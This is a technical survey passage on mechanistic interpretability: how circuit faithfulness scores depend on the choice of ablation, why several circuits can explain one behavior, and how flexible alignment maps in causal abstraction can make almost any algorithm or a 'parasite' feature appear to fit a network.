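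Zero ablation and resampling therefore favor different circuits. Whether h3 belongs in the circuit depends on whether producing the constant is part of the behavior one wants to explain. Testing only on this input also misses a fault in the circuit of h1 and h3, which scores 0 under zero ablation on (2, 5) because only h2 is active there.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found the same disagreement in a small transformer whose workings were known in advance because a tool called Tracr had compiled its weights from a program. The program reports what proportion of the characters so far are x's. One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input, so the correct circuit includes it under zero ablation but not under resampling. Earlier researchers had defined the correct circuit by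 zero ablation and then searched for it with resampling, so three search algorithms appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit by resampling and made all three algorithms ablate individual connections, each recovered it perfectly.

Miller and colleagues also rescored the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had reported that it recovered 87% of the model's preference, using mean ablation of whole components at chosen word positions. Ablating individual connections instead, which fits the proposed circuit more closely, gave a median well above 100%. Resampling instead of using mean ablation lowered the scores, as did ablating at every word position. Scores for individual sentences varied so much that a few reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model on average, but not on many individual sentences. The seven earlier studies that Miller and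 colleagues compared had all used different procedures.

A high faithfulness score doesn't show what the parts of a circuit do. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, also tests claims about their functions. The researcher states which features of the input a part responds to, then replaces the part's value with its value on another input that shares those features. If the claim is right, the behavior should remain.

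If h1 depends only on x1, replacing its value on (5, 2) with its value from (5, 4) should not change the output. The replacement changes h1 from 3 to 1 and the output drops to 1, so the claim fails. The claim that h1 depends only on x1 − x2 passes when the value comes from (9, 6), because the output stays the same. In its full form, the method treats every path from input to output separately. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the method impractical for language models.

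### A benchmark with two scores

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, addressed part of this problem by standardizing the procedure, with resampling, four language models and a hidden test set. Each search method produces circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the network, and the benchmark summarizes their faithfulness in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is roughly the average score across sizes, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is roughly the average distance from 1, and lower is better. A method whose circuits score 0.5 at half the sizes and 1.5 at the other half has a CPR of 1, which looks perfect, but a CMD of 0.5.

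*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) suggests using CPR to find the parts that help a model do well, and CMD to explain everything the model does, including its mistakes. In the task, the best CMD scores on IOI were between 0.01 and 0.03, compared with about 0.7 for randomly chosen circuits. The best CMD score on a set of difficult school science questions was 0.18.

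CPR and CMD can rank the same methods in opposite orders. In September 2026, *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reported first place on the benchmark's leaderboard, with an average score of 5.6. A month later, *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compared that method with a new one on twelve combinations of model and task. The earlier method had the higher CPR, but mostly because its circuits overshot the full model. On 1 − CMD, where a perfect method would total 12, the earlier method totaled 1.0 and the new one 9.1.

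*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) criticizes CMD as well, because a method can get a bad score for correctly identifying parts with strong negative effects. Including those parts in a small circuit lowers its faithfulness. Both measures also concern only where a behavior happens. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that researchers have done much less to measure how well an explanation describes what the parts of a circuit do.

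### How many circuits pass

A circuit with a perfect score may be one of many. Méloux and colleagues enumerated the circuits in small networks. In one XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons, they found 85 circuits that made no errors. On average, each circuit's neurons could be consistently read as logic gates, such as AND or OR, in about 536 ways, which gave 45,543 explanations in total.

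The researchers also started from an algorithm and looked for places in the network that behaved like its steps. They tested only two candidate algorithms but found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one reading.

These networks learned functions with only four distinct inputs, apart from added noise, so many explanations could fit. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found that more than one can also fit a language model, even though its far more varied inputs might narrow the choice. They searched GPT-2 for IOI circuits, with a penalty for reusing connections from an earlier result. Two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both chose the right name every time under zero ablation. They shared only 96 connections,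 or 4.1% of all those in either circuit. With either circuit removed, the rest of the network did about as well as guessing between the two names.

The 4.1% figure may overstate how different the circuits are, because it weights every connection equally. After 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit, but those 11 alone produced the right name over 90% of the time, and three of them produced it 86.7% of the time. When the researchers excluded those three, they found no circuit for the whole task with an accuracy above 80%.

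Chen and colleagues still deny that the three connections are an essential core. When they split the task by the order of the names, they found good circuits for each half that used none of the three. Removing any one of the three also left the model's accuracy at 99.8% or higher, though removing any two cut it to about 31%. The circuits for the task as originally defined did share an important set of connections, but no single connection in it was indispensable.

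In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked a similar question about groups of neurons. The interpretability company Goodfire had shown that removing 18 neurons from the language model Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz selected groups of 12 neurons in smaller models and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group.

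In the first experiment, a model answered ten questions about capital cities. Setting the 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other questions also had almost no effect, because those values were nearly the same on every question, like h3 in the small network. The model needed the neurons' output, but there was no sign that they carried information about a particular city, even though the 27% drop would normally count as good evidence that they help to identify the capital.

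The second experiment used questions that take two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with those from the first step, "Who is the main character?" In 28 of 32 cases across three models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer, "Simba", to the right one. Replacing the values of random neurons never did this. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each cause the change.

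Alternatives were more common when the model only weakly preferred the right answer. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a weak preference and 4 of the 13 with a strong one, although Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data. If a model is close to changing its answer, many different interventions can make it do so. Finding several sufficient groups in such a case is therefore weak evidence that the model has several mechanisms.

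### Whether the rivals are rivals

Different circuits might also be different samples of one mechanism. A complete list of connections could be too specific an explanation, much as "scarlet" is too specific a cause of the peck when a pigeon pecks at anything red.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each model saw a sequence of words, then its first five words again, and had to supply the sixth. The researchers used five sets of words: four frequency bands, from rarer to very common, and a mixture of all four. They ran the same search three times for each set in each model, which produced 75 circuits.

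In the largest model, two circuits for different frequency bands shared on average 37% of their combined connections, while two circuits for the same band shared 38%. Most of the difference between bands therefore came from rerunning the search, so the low overlap is weak evidence that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

The circuits were more alike in what they did. The researchers started with the connections that all five conditions shared and added those that had appeared for only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the condition the added connections came from and by 73 points on the others, so those connections weren't specific to one kind of word. In all but the smallest model, the connections that appeared in at least three conditions recovered nearly all of a full circuit's accuracy.

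The team also checked that its tests could detect a real difference. It trained small transformers to copy a word after one cue and recall a memorized word after a different cue, and confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. The tests then detected differences in both function and structure.

But the Pythia circuits were not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92% accurate on common ones, while circuits found with common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to circuit size, since the circuits for rarer words had more connections.

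How similar the circuits look also depends on how finely one describes them. In the largest model, the core shared by all conditions was about 85 percentage points more accurate when the researchers kept every outgoing connection of its components instead of only the selected ones. Makou and colleagues call this increase inflation, because the looser test also includes many connections that the search had rejected, but it could also mean that the circuits agree at the level of components.

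Any two conflicting explanations of a network can be made to agree by describing them coarsely enough. For example, XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". These are different procedures, and they match only if the network is described as computing XOR, which leaves out how it does so. A useful test of whether two explanations are the same has to ignore differences in wiring but not differences in procedure.

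*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a test for whether two interpretations are equivalent. It defines them as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can check every model, so the paper estimates equivalence with a score called congruity, which doesn't require knowing what either interpretation is.

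To compare two models, the researchers first make variants of each by altering parts outside its circuit. These changes should leave the interpretation intact. They then ask whether each model's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. Their measure of distance depends on how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other, so a rotation makes no difference. With n rounds, and therefore 2n comparisons, let s be the number in which a model is closer to its own variant. Then

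congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If a model is closer to its own variant only half the time, the activations do not distinguish the two models, so s equals n and congruity is 1. If a model is always closer to its own variant, s equals 2n and congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva calibrated the congruity score on transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures for this task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 transformers for each. Congruity was high between models with the same procedure. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting models. On IOI, it averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between the two, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

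Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. GPT-2's ordinary next-word prediction had a congruity of 0.48 with its method for naming parts of speech, and it is unclear how much of a procedure two tasks with that score share. The test also needs a circuit first, because researchers have to know which parts they can safely alter. If several circuits pass the faithfulness test, researchers could get different variants depending on which circuit they start from.

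Sun and Toneva compared whole models, while Chen and colleagues found competing circuits within one model. Applying Sun and Toneva's test to these circuits would mean running each as a separate model, which again requires choosing an ablation. Sun and Toneva also define an interpretation differently from Méloux and colleagues. They don't count an algorithm's location as part of it, so under their definition many of the 45,543 explanations of the XOR network might be equivalent, though not those that describe different algorithms.

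### Accepting several explanations or asking for more

One response is to give up on uniqueness. Méloux and colleagues observe that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict or control what a network does. Chen and colleagues similarly recommend treating a circuit as one of many valid realizations of a behavior. A single circuit seems enough for prediction, as long as it predicts well. But someone who wants to remove a behavior needs to know about the alternative circuits, because the model may keep using them. In GPT-2, cutting one of the three important IOI connections has almost no effect.

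Researchers who want a single explanation can add criteria. The obvious one is to choose the smallest circuit, but Méloux and colleagues found that this did not single out one explanation in their networks. They also doubt that one extra neuron justifies dismissing an entirely different account. Makou and colleagues suggest repeating a search and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs. This removes connections found by chance, but it could also discard a genuine backup that the search finds only occasionally. Yavuz recommends resampling from comparable inputs as well as testing random neurons, which would have shown that the result on capital cities was misleading.

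Another option is to require a circuit to reproduce more of the network's behavior. Chen and colleagues ran one search method with two goals. The two least similar IOI circuits shared 6% of their combined connections when a circuit only had to choose the right name, and 34% when it had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. Méloux and colleagues found a similar effect in their small networks, which allowed fewer explanations per task when they had to learn up to four logic gates at once. Some disagreement remained in both experiments.

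Méloux and colleagues also propose stricter requirements, drawn from the theory of causal abstraction. An explanation would have to account for all of the network's internal states, and anyone who left a part out would have to show that it made no causal difference.

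## Causal abstraction and its limits

Causal abstraction tests whether the parts of a network do what a researcher thinks they do, which a faithfulness score does not establish. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm, matches its steps to parts of the network, and checks whether changing a step has the same effect as changing the matching part.

The result of a causal abstraction test depends on the alignment map, the function that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. If researchers allow any map at all, almost every algorithm for a task passes the test on almost every network that solves the task. Much of the debate is therefore about which maps to allow.

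### Matching interventions at two levels

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of other variables. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value. Networks and algorithms are both causal models in this sense. A network's variables are usually its neurons, and an algorithm's variables are its inputs, intermediate results and output.

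Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write a causal model as a pair (V, F), where V is the set of variables and F contains a function for each of them. Run(M) is the list of values that the variables take when the model M runs, and M_i is the model after an intervention i. Let L be a detailed model, such as a network, and H a simple one. An exact transformation from L to H consists of a function τ that translates states and a function ω that translates interventions, such that

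τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. One can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or one can translate the intervention first and run the algorithm. Both routes must lead to the same state.

Constructive abstraction also requires each variable X in the algorithm to have its own group of neurons, with no overlap between groups, and a function π_X that computes the value of X from that group alone. Some neurons may belong to no group. Together, the functions π_X make up τ, and setting all the neurons in X's group counts as setting X.

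### A network that compares two pairs

Psychologists sometimes test abstract reasoning in children and animals by showing them two pairs of objects and asking whether the pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A simple circuit for this task has four inputs, A1 to A4, each 0 or 1. B1 is 1 if A1 equals A2, and B2 is 1 if A3 equals A4. The output C is 1 if B1 equals B2.

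Geiger and colleagues built a small ReLU network that implements this circuit. Its first hidden layer contains two copies of the network that computes |x1 − x2|:

p1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), p2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

p3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), p4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

Let a = p1 + p2 and b = p3 + p4, which are the distances within the two pairs. The second hidden layer and the output are

q1 = ReLU(a − b), q2 = ReLU(b − a), q3 = ReLU(a), q4 = ReLU(b)

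y = ReLU(q1 + q2 − 0.99·q3 − 0.99·q4)

The output therefore equals ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b)), and zero means "same relation".

| Inputs | a | b | y | C in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs match | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Only one pair matches | 0 or 1 | 1 or 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Neither pair matches | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The alignment assigns p1 and p2 to B1, p3 and p4 to B2, and y to C. B1 is 1 when p1 equals p2, B2 is 1 when p3 equals p4, and C is 1 when y is zero. The second hidden layer belongs to no group.

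An interchange intervention can test this alignment by copying in a value from another input, as resampling does. With (0, 0, 1, 0) as the base input, only the first pair matches, so the first hidden layer is (0, 0, 1, 0) and the output is 0.01. We then replace p1 and p2 with their values from the source input (1, 0, 1, 1), which are 1 and 0. The hidden layer becomes (1, 0, 1, 0), so a and b are both 1, the total before the last ReLU is −1.98, and the output is 0. The circuit predicts the same change. The first pair in the source doesn't match, so B1 goes from 1 to 0. B1 now equals B2, so C goes from 0 to 1.

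A wrong alignment fails. Suppose a researcher assigns only p1 to B1. With (0, 0, 0, 0) as the base and (0, 1, 0, 0) as the source, C should change from 1 to 0 according to the circuit. But p1 is zero on both inputs, so exchanging its value leaves the output at "same relation".

The alignment also has a limit that the two-neuron network shares. If someone forces p1 and p2 both to 1 while the second pair matches, then under the alignment B1 is 1, because the two values are equal, and C should be 1. But a is 2 and the output is 0.02, so C is 0. Geiger and colleagues allow the functions π_X to be undefined on some states, so one can leave out the states that no input produces. Interchange interventions on their own never put a group into such a state, because they copy values that the group takes on some input.

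### Searching for an alignment

Trained networks are seldom this tidy. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger et al., 2024) studied a network that had learned the same task from examples. No grouping of its neurons matched the circuit, but rotating a layer's activation vectors revealed a match. The alignment map then uses a reversible function φ to rewrite the activation vector in new coordinates, and the functions π_X read each variable from its own group of those coordinates.

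They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the rotation. The researcher picks an algorithm and decides how many coordinates each variable gets. The algorithm runs on a base input, but with one variable set to the value it has on a source input, and the result is the target output. The network then runs on both inputs. The researcher rotates both activation vectors, copies the variable's coordinates from source to base, rotates the base vector back and completes the base run. Training adjusts only the rotation, not the network, to make the network's outputs match the targets.

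If a variable has a single coordinate, along a direction v of length one, the exchange is

h′ = h_base + (v · (h_source − h_base)) v

In the network that computes |x1 − x2|, let v be the direction (1, −1)/√2, and suppose the base is (5, 2) and the source is (1, 2). The formula gives (3, 4). The difference between these two numbers is −1, as in the source, while their sum is 7, as in the base. The network outputs 1, as the algorithm "subtract and drop the sign" predicts.

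The usual score is interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of new interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. In a task with two equally common answers, guessing scores 50%.

Imperfect scores are hard to interpret. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that follows the equality circuit except on one pair of inputs, which it wrongly treats as equal. A circuit with that mistake built in would fit the network perfectly, but the equality circuit may explain more because it is simpler and lets us say that the network made an error.

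### Why almost any algorithm can be made to fit

The definition of causal abstraction does not require φ to be a rotation, which is a restrictive choice. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if φ can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions. This result holds when the tests use only interventions that exchange values between inputs.

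The first assumption is that the possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as texts or digital images can. The second is that different inputs give different activation vectors in every layer. The third is that every layer has, for each possible answer, an activation vector that produces it. The fourth is that the network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer. The fifth is that the network solves the task.

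The proof builds a map that works like a lookup table. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the inputs are numbered. Since every input has its own activation vector, φ can send the vector for input 17 to (17, 17) and the vector for input 42 to (42, 42). Each new coordinate identifies the input, so one can read any variable of any algorithm from the first coordinate alone. The second coordinate retains everything else.

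An interchange intervention on the first coordinate, with input 17 as the base and input 42 as the source, gives (42, 17). No input produces this pair, so φ can match it with any unused activation vector. The proof uses a vector from which the network gives the same output as the algorithm would with the variable from input 42 and everything else from input 17. There are always enough vectors because the set of possible interchanges is countable and the set of suitable vectors is uncountable. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

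The assumptions are mild for language models, but not for every network. Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second assumption with probability one, if we ignore numerical rounding. The hand-built equality network violates it. The inputs (0, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 0) give the same values in its first hidden layer, because that layer keeps only differences. An algorithm that stores the value of x1 at that point therefore has no alignment with this layer, whatever φ is.

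The theorem guarantees that a map exists but not that anyone could find it. To test whether one could be found in practice, the researchers trained reversible neural networks to serve as φ. They began with small networks that had learned the equality task, each with three layers of 16 neurons. When φ was a rotation, the circuit's two comparisons were easy to find in the early layers and much harder to find in the third, which suggests that the networks store the comparisons early and don't keep them after using them. When φ was the more flexible map, the score was nearly perfect in all three layers, so it no longer indicated where the computation happens. The flexible map also scored over 80% on networks with random weights.

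The map failed on one algorithm, which stores the whole first object and makes all its comparisons at the end; the score stayed near 50%. With only 1,000 training examples, the map scored over 99% on those examples, so it probably lacked the capacity to memorize a larger set.

Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters on the IOI task. The algorithm for this task has a single variable, which records whether the person who gives something is the first or the second one mentioned. The two smaller models never learned the task. But the flexible map reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on all four models before training, when their weights were random and none could do the task.

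The theorem doesn't cover these cases because it assumes that the network solves the task. An exact abstraction requires the network to match the algorithm even without interventions, and a random network does not. But the score counts only runs with an intervention, where the map φ can learn the task itself and steer the network to the right answer. When the researchers trained a map for the smallest random model, its error stayed flat for thousands of steps and then suddenly dropped.

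Scores for rotations tracked the largest model's ability more closely, rising as the model improved and approaching 100% only after full training. Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify favoring linear maps on this basis. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may be performing part of the task themselves. The researchers call the choice between linear and unrestricted maps the non-linear representation dilemma, because linear maps may miss information that a network stores in a nonlinear way, while unrestricted maps find any algorithm researchers look for.

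### The same problem in philosophy

Philosophers met this problem decades earlier when they asked what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation. Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states. Suppose the automaton alternates between states A and B for seven steps. A rock passes through seven slightly different physical states in the same time. If we call the first, third, fifth and seventh of these "A" and the others "B", the rock has gone through the sequence ABABABA. John Searle wrote in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that the wall behind his back was implementing the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecule movements in it has the same structure as the program. He concluded that computation is something observers assign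 to an object rather than a physical fact about it.

David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that Putnam's labels describe only what happened to the rock on one occasion. To implement an automaton, an object must also be one that would have followed the automaton's rules if it had been in a different state. Chalmers found that this condition was still too easy to satisfy for an automaton whose states have no parts. He therefore described computations using states with several components. Each component must correspond to a separate part of the object, and the causal relations between the parts must mirror the rules of the computation.

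Causal abstraction makes both of Chalmers's requirements precise. Interventions test the what-if claims, and separate groups of neurons serve as the separate parts. Geiger and colleagues therefore see the 2025 theorem as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's, since every algorithm still qualifies under both requirements. But the theorem uses a different notion of parts. After an arbitrary φ, the groups consist of new coordinates, each of which can depend on every neuron in the layer. The theorem also applies only to networks that already solve the task, while Putnam thought his argument applied to any rock.

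The theorem is also a mathematical version of Franklin-Hall's variables problem, since an unrestricted φ allows any variable computable from the activations.

Geiger and colleagues accept the consequence. If the aim is only to control one network on one fixed task, they see no reason to ask for more than an abstraction under some reversible φ, because anyone who had the map could use it to make the network do whatever the algorithm implies. They add that a true claim of this kind may explain very little, and illustrate this with a second circuit for the equality task. This circuit first computes D1, whether the first pair matches, and then computes the final answer D2 in one step from all four inputs. It never separately computes whether the second pair matches, yet B2, if defined as "D1 equals D2", has the right value on every input.

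Under this definition, an intervention may have to rewrite part of the circuit instead of just setting a value in it. Setting B1 to 1, for example, requires setting D1 to 1 and replacing the rule for D2 with one that looks only at the second pair. Most people would say that this circuit solves the task in a different way. Geiger and colleagues think this intuition concerns what makes a good explanation, such as whether it predicts behavior on new inputs, and they prefer not to build it into the definition of implementation. Passing the test is therefore only a minimum requirement when choosing between frameworks.

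### Parasite features under linear maps

The obvious remedy, allowing only linear maps, rules out the lookup table in the proof, because a linear map cannot give every input an arbitrary code of its own. But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) showed that linear maps can still find variables that a network doesn't use.

Their example uses an ordinary English language model. After "The keys next to the counter", the number of the subject determines whether the next word is "is" or "are". The subject's gender has no such effect, so "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" both continue with "is". If we add a neuron that outputs −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones but has no outgoing connections, the model behaves exactly as before.

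Even so, a linear map can make gender appear to control the verb. Write the relevant part of the activation vector as (gender, number), where the model says "are" if the second entry is positive. The man is at (−1, −1) and the woman at (1, −1). With a linear map that isn't a rotation, an exchange can read along one direction r and write along another direction w:

h′ = h_base + (r · (h_source − h_base)) w

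The only requirement is that r · w = 1. For example, r can be (1, 0), which reads gender, and w can be (1, 1). With the man as the base and the woman as the source, the exchange adds 2 × (1, 1) and gives (1, 1). This makes the number entry positive, so the model outputs "are". Exchanging values between two feminine subjects changes nothing.

Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. It joins two directions that the model doesn't connect, one that separates the inputs into groups and one that steers the output. They prove that a linear map can do this whenever both directions exist and the groups are far apart compared with the spread within each group. The shift along the steering direction can then be large enough to carry any activation vector across the output boundary when the two inputs belong to different groups, but too small to carry any across when they belong to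 the same group.

A rotation reads and writes along the same direction and cannot amplify anything. In the example, the direction (1, 1)/√2 moves the man's activations only to (0, 0), which is on the boundary. If the extra neuron were to output −2 and 2 instead, the same rotation would move them from (−2, −1) to (0, 1), and the model would output "are". Rotations can therefore find parasite features too, but only if the inputs are much further apart. A second theorem gives the general conditions for this.

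The researchers then looked for parasite features in real models, without adding any neurons. They used maps that rotate the whole activation vector and then apply a linear map to two of the new coordinates, which makes them slightly more flexible than rotations. For the agreement task, they trained maps on 400 pairs of sentences to make a feminine subject produce a plural verb. The more flexible maps had a stronger effect than rotations in Pythia-1B and Qwen2-1.5B. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, the more flexible maps multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17, compared with about 8 for rotations. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations did just as well, with a factor of about 13 compared with about 12 for the more flexible maps.

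The addition task is more worrying than the agreement task because its hypothesis is reasonable, whereas the agreement task is deliberate nonsense and nobody would mistake its result for a discovery. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark proposes that the model might compute whether to carry a one. If so, replacing the carry variable in 27 + 64 with its value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map appeared to find one.

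Three further tests suggest that this variable is a parasite too:

- The researchers trained maps to make the carry change the answer by n instead of 10. This worked at least 96.6% of the time for every n from 1 to 9, although no method of addition uses a carry worth 7.
- When they removed the two coordinates that the map had found, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of coordinates left it at 99.1% on average.
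- They moved activation vectors across the plane of those two coordinates and recorded the outputs. The inputs separated along one direction, but the answer changed along a perpendicular one. For real agreement between subject and verb in number, both happened along the same direction.

The removal test is weaker than it looks, because models can compensate for removed parts. The first test shows that the map could have produced the result whether or not the model uses a carry variable. Llama may still represent the carry in a nonlinear way that these maps can't capture.

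In a last example, the researchers used sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and asked the model for the sentiment. They trained a map to make the topic (entertainment or food) control the answer instead of the adjectives. On sentences with nouns and adjectives absent from the map's training data, the exchange made the intended answer about 37 times more probable relative to the other. A parasite feature can therefore work on new words, as a real feature would.

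### The subspace illusion

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) described a closely related problem three years before the work on parasite features. It considered a direction that separates the inputs but has no effect on later layers, and a second, "dormant" direction that has a strong effect but doesn't vary between inputs. Exchanging values along a direction halfway between the two can change the output, although neither direction carries information from the input to the output.

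Suppose the first coordinate is disconnected, meaning that later layers ignore it, and the second is dormant, meaning that it can affect the output but is zero for both inputs. The inputs are at (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Exchanging their values along (1, 1)/√2 moves the first input to (0, 1), which activates the dormant coordinate and changes the output. Makelov and colleagues argued that the direction is an illusion, because the exchange works only by drawing on the disconnected part of the activation vector.

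Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that this argument would also count genuine features as illusory. A network may store a feature along one direction while the next layer reads along a slightly different one. Part of the feature's direction then has no effect on later layers, though the feature is genuine. Suppose singular and plural subjects are at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and the next layer reads only the second coordinate. An exchange along (1, 1)/√2 moves the singular subject to exactly where the plural one is. Half of this movement is in a coordinate that the next layer ignores, but the exchange is not illusory. They also argued that the supposed illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating an exchange, and depend on what one means by a cause.

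Sutter and colleagues think the mistake is to connect two directions that the model keeps apart, and they treat the cases of Makelov and colleagues as special examples of it. They accept that using an ignored part of the activation vector is not wrong in itself. In a parasite feature, the model may use both directions, but for different purposes. The steering direction in the agreement task is the one the model normally uses for number, so the exchange can produce an activation vector similar to those from ordinary sentences. Looking for unusual activations would then not reveal the problem.

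This answer depends on knowing which directions a model keeps separate, a notion that Sutter and colleagues admit is informal. One sign they offer is that the concepts are unrelated in the training data, as gender and verb number are in English. Another is that moving along one direction leaves the effect of the other unchanged. Using the first sign requires knowing beforehand which concepts are related, and a researcher exploring an unfamiliar behavior often doesn't know this.

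### Proposed repairs

One could penalize complicated maps, so that a perfect score counts for more when the map is simple. Interpretability researchers tried this earlier with probes, which are classifiers that predict some property from a network's activations. A powerful enough probe can learn the property itself instead of reading it from the network. Some researchers compared a probe's accuracy with its accuracy on arbitrary labels, and others measured the probe's description length, but Sutter and colleagues (2025) say that the field never settled how to weigh accuracy against complexity. They also report that the flexible map for a random language model stopped working on names not seen in training. This suggests testing maps on unseen inputs, which doesn't require measuring complexity.

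Researchers could easily adapt the comparison with arbitrary labels by running a nonsense task alongside every real one and reporting both scores. If a class of maps can make a subject's gender control the verb, or make a carry worth 7, then a high score from the same class on a plausible hypothesis is weak evidence for that hypothesis. This check would have cast doubt on the carry variable immediately, though it can't show that a particular result is genuine.

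A more mathematical proposal restricts how φ may mix coordinates. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) note that a concept may take up a block of several coordinates. A learning method can often recover a block as a whole without determining the coordinates inside it, so two models may represent the same block differently. They ask which changes of coordinates preserve every constructive abstraction in which each concept has its own block.

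Their theorem, published in October 2026, gives an exact answer. A reversible change T preserves all these abstractions if and only if it has the form

T = σ ∘ D

where D rewrites each block separately, in any reversible way, and σ then reorders the coordinates. The researcher has to keep track of where each block ends up.

If new coordinates mix variables from different blocks, a simple intervention can become one that depends on the rest of the state. For example, let x1 and x2 be 0 or 1 and belong to different blocks, and let the new coordinates be y1 = x1 XOR x2 and y2 = x2. Setting x1 to 0 now means setting y1 to the current value of y2, which is 1 if (x1, x2) starts at (1, 1) and 0 if it starts at (1, 0). The equality circuit that never computes whether the second pair is equal has the same problem, since B2 mixes D1 with D2.

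If researchers had independent grounds for the blocks, the rule would exclude the worst cases because they mix blocks. The lookup table mixes all of them, since every coordinate must contain information about the whole input, and the parasite in the agreement example mixes gender with number. The rule is also less restrictive than requiring linear maps, because it allows any reversible function inside a block. It could accommodate concepts that a network stores nonlinearly.

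The theorem takes the blocks as given, however. Other results show that independent subspace analysis can find the blocks when they vary independently of each other, and that additive decoders can find them when the data is a sum of separate contributions, one from each block. It is not clear that a language model's activations meet either condition.

Zaghw and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with two blocks of two numbers each, using autoencoders, which are networks that compress data and then rebuild it. They trained one as a reference and ten others from different starting points, and kept the four of those ten that rebuilt the data accurately enough. They then changed one concept in the reference model and transferred the change to these four by matching blocks between the models. The result always came close to the data the changed concept should have produced, with a normalized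 error of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for ordinary reconstruction.

This shows that an intervention on a block can carry over between models that use different coordinates. But the autoencoders' structure matched how the researchers had generated the data, and they used the concepts' known values to identify each block. In a language model, nobody has such values for a concept they haven't thought of yet, and choosing the blocks is much the same problem as choosing the units of explanation.

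## Predicting new interventions and new inputs

Researchers fit an alignment map by adjusting it until a network and an algorithm agree on a set of known cases. A flexible enough map can produce this agreement even if the network doesn't use the algorithm. A stricter test is to fix the map and check whether the network and the algorithm still agree on cases that weren't used to fit it.

The new cases can be inputs, interventions or combinations of interventions. Interventions can distinguish the three exact accounts of the two-neuron network that computes |x1 − x2|, but new inputs can't, because all three accounts predict the network's output on every new input. The input (5, 2) gives hidden values of 3 and 0. Under the direction account, the output is the absolute value of h1 − h2.

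| Intervention on (5, 2) | Network's output | Neuron account | Direction account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set h1 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set h2 to 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Set h1 to 0 and h2 to 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

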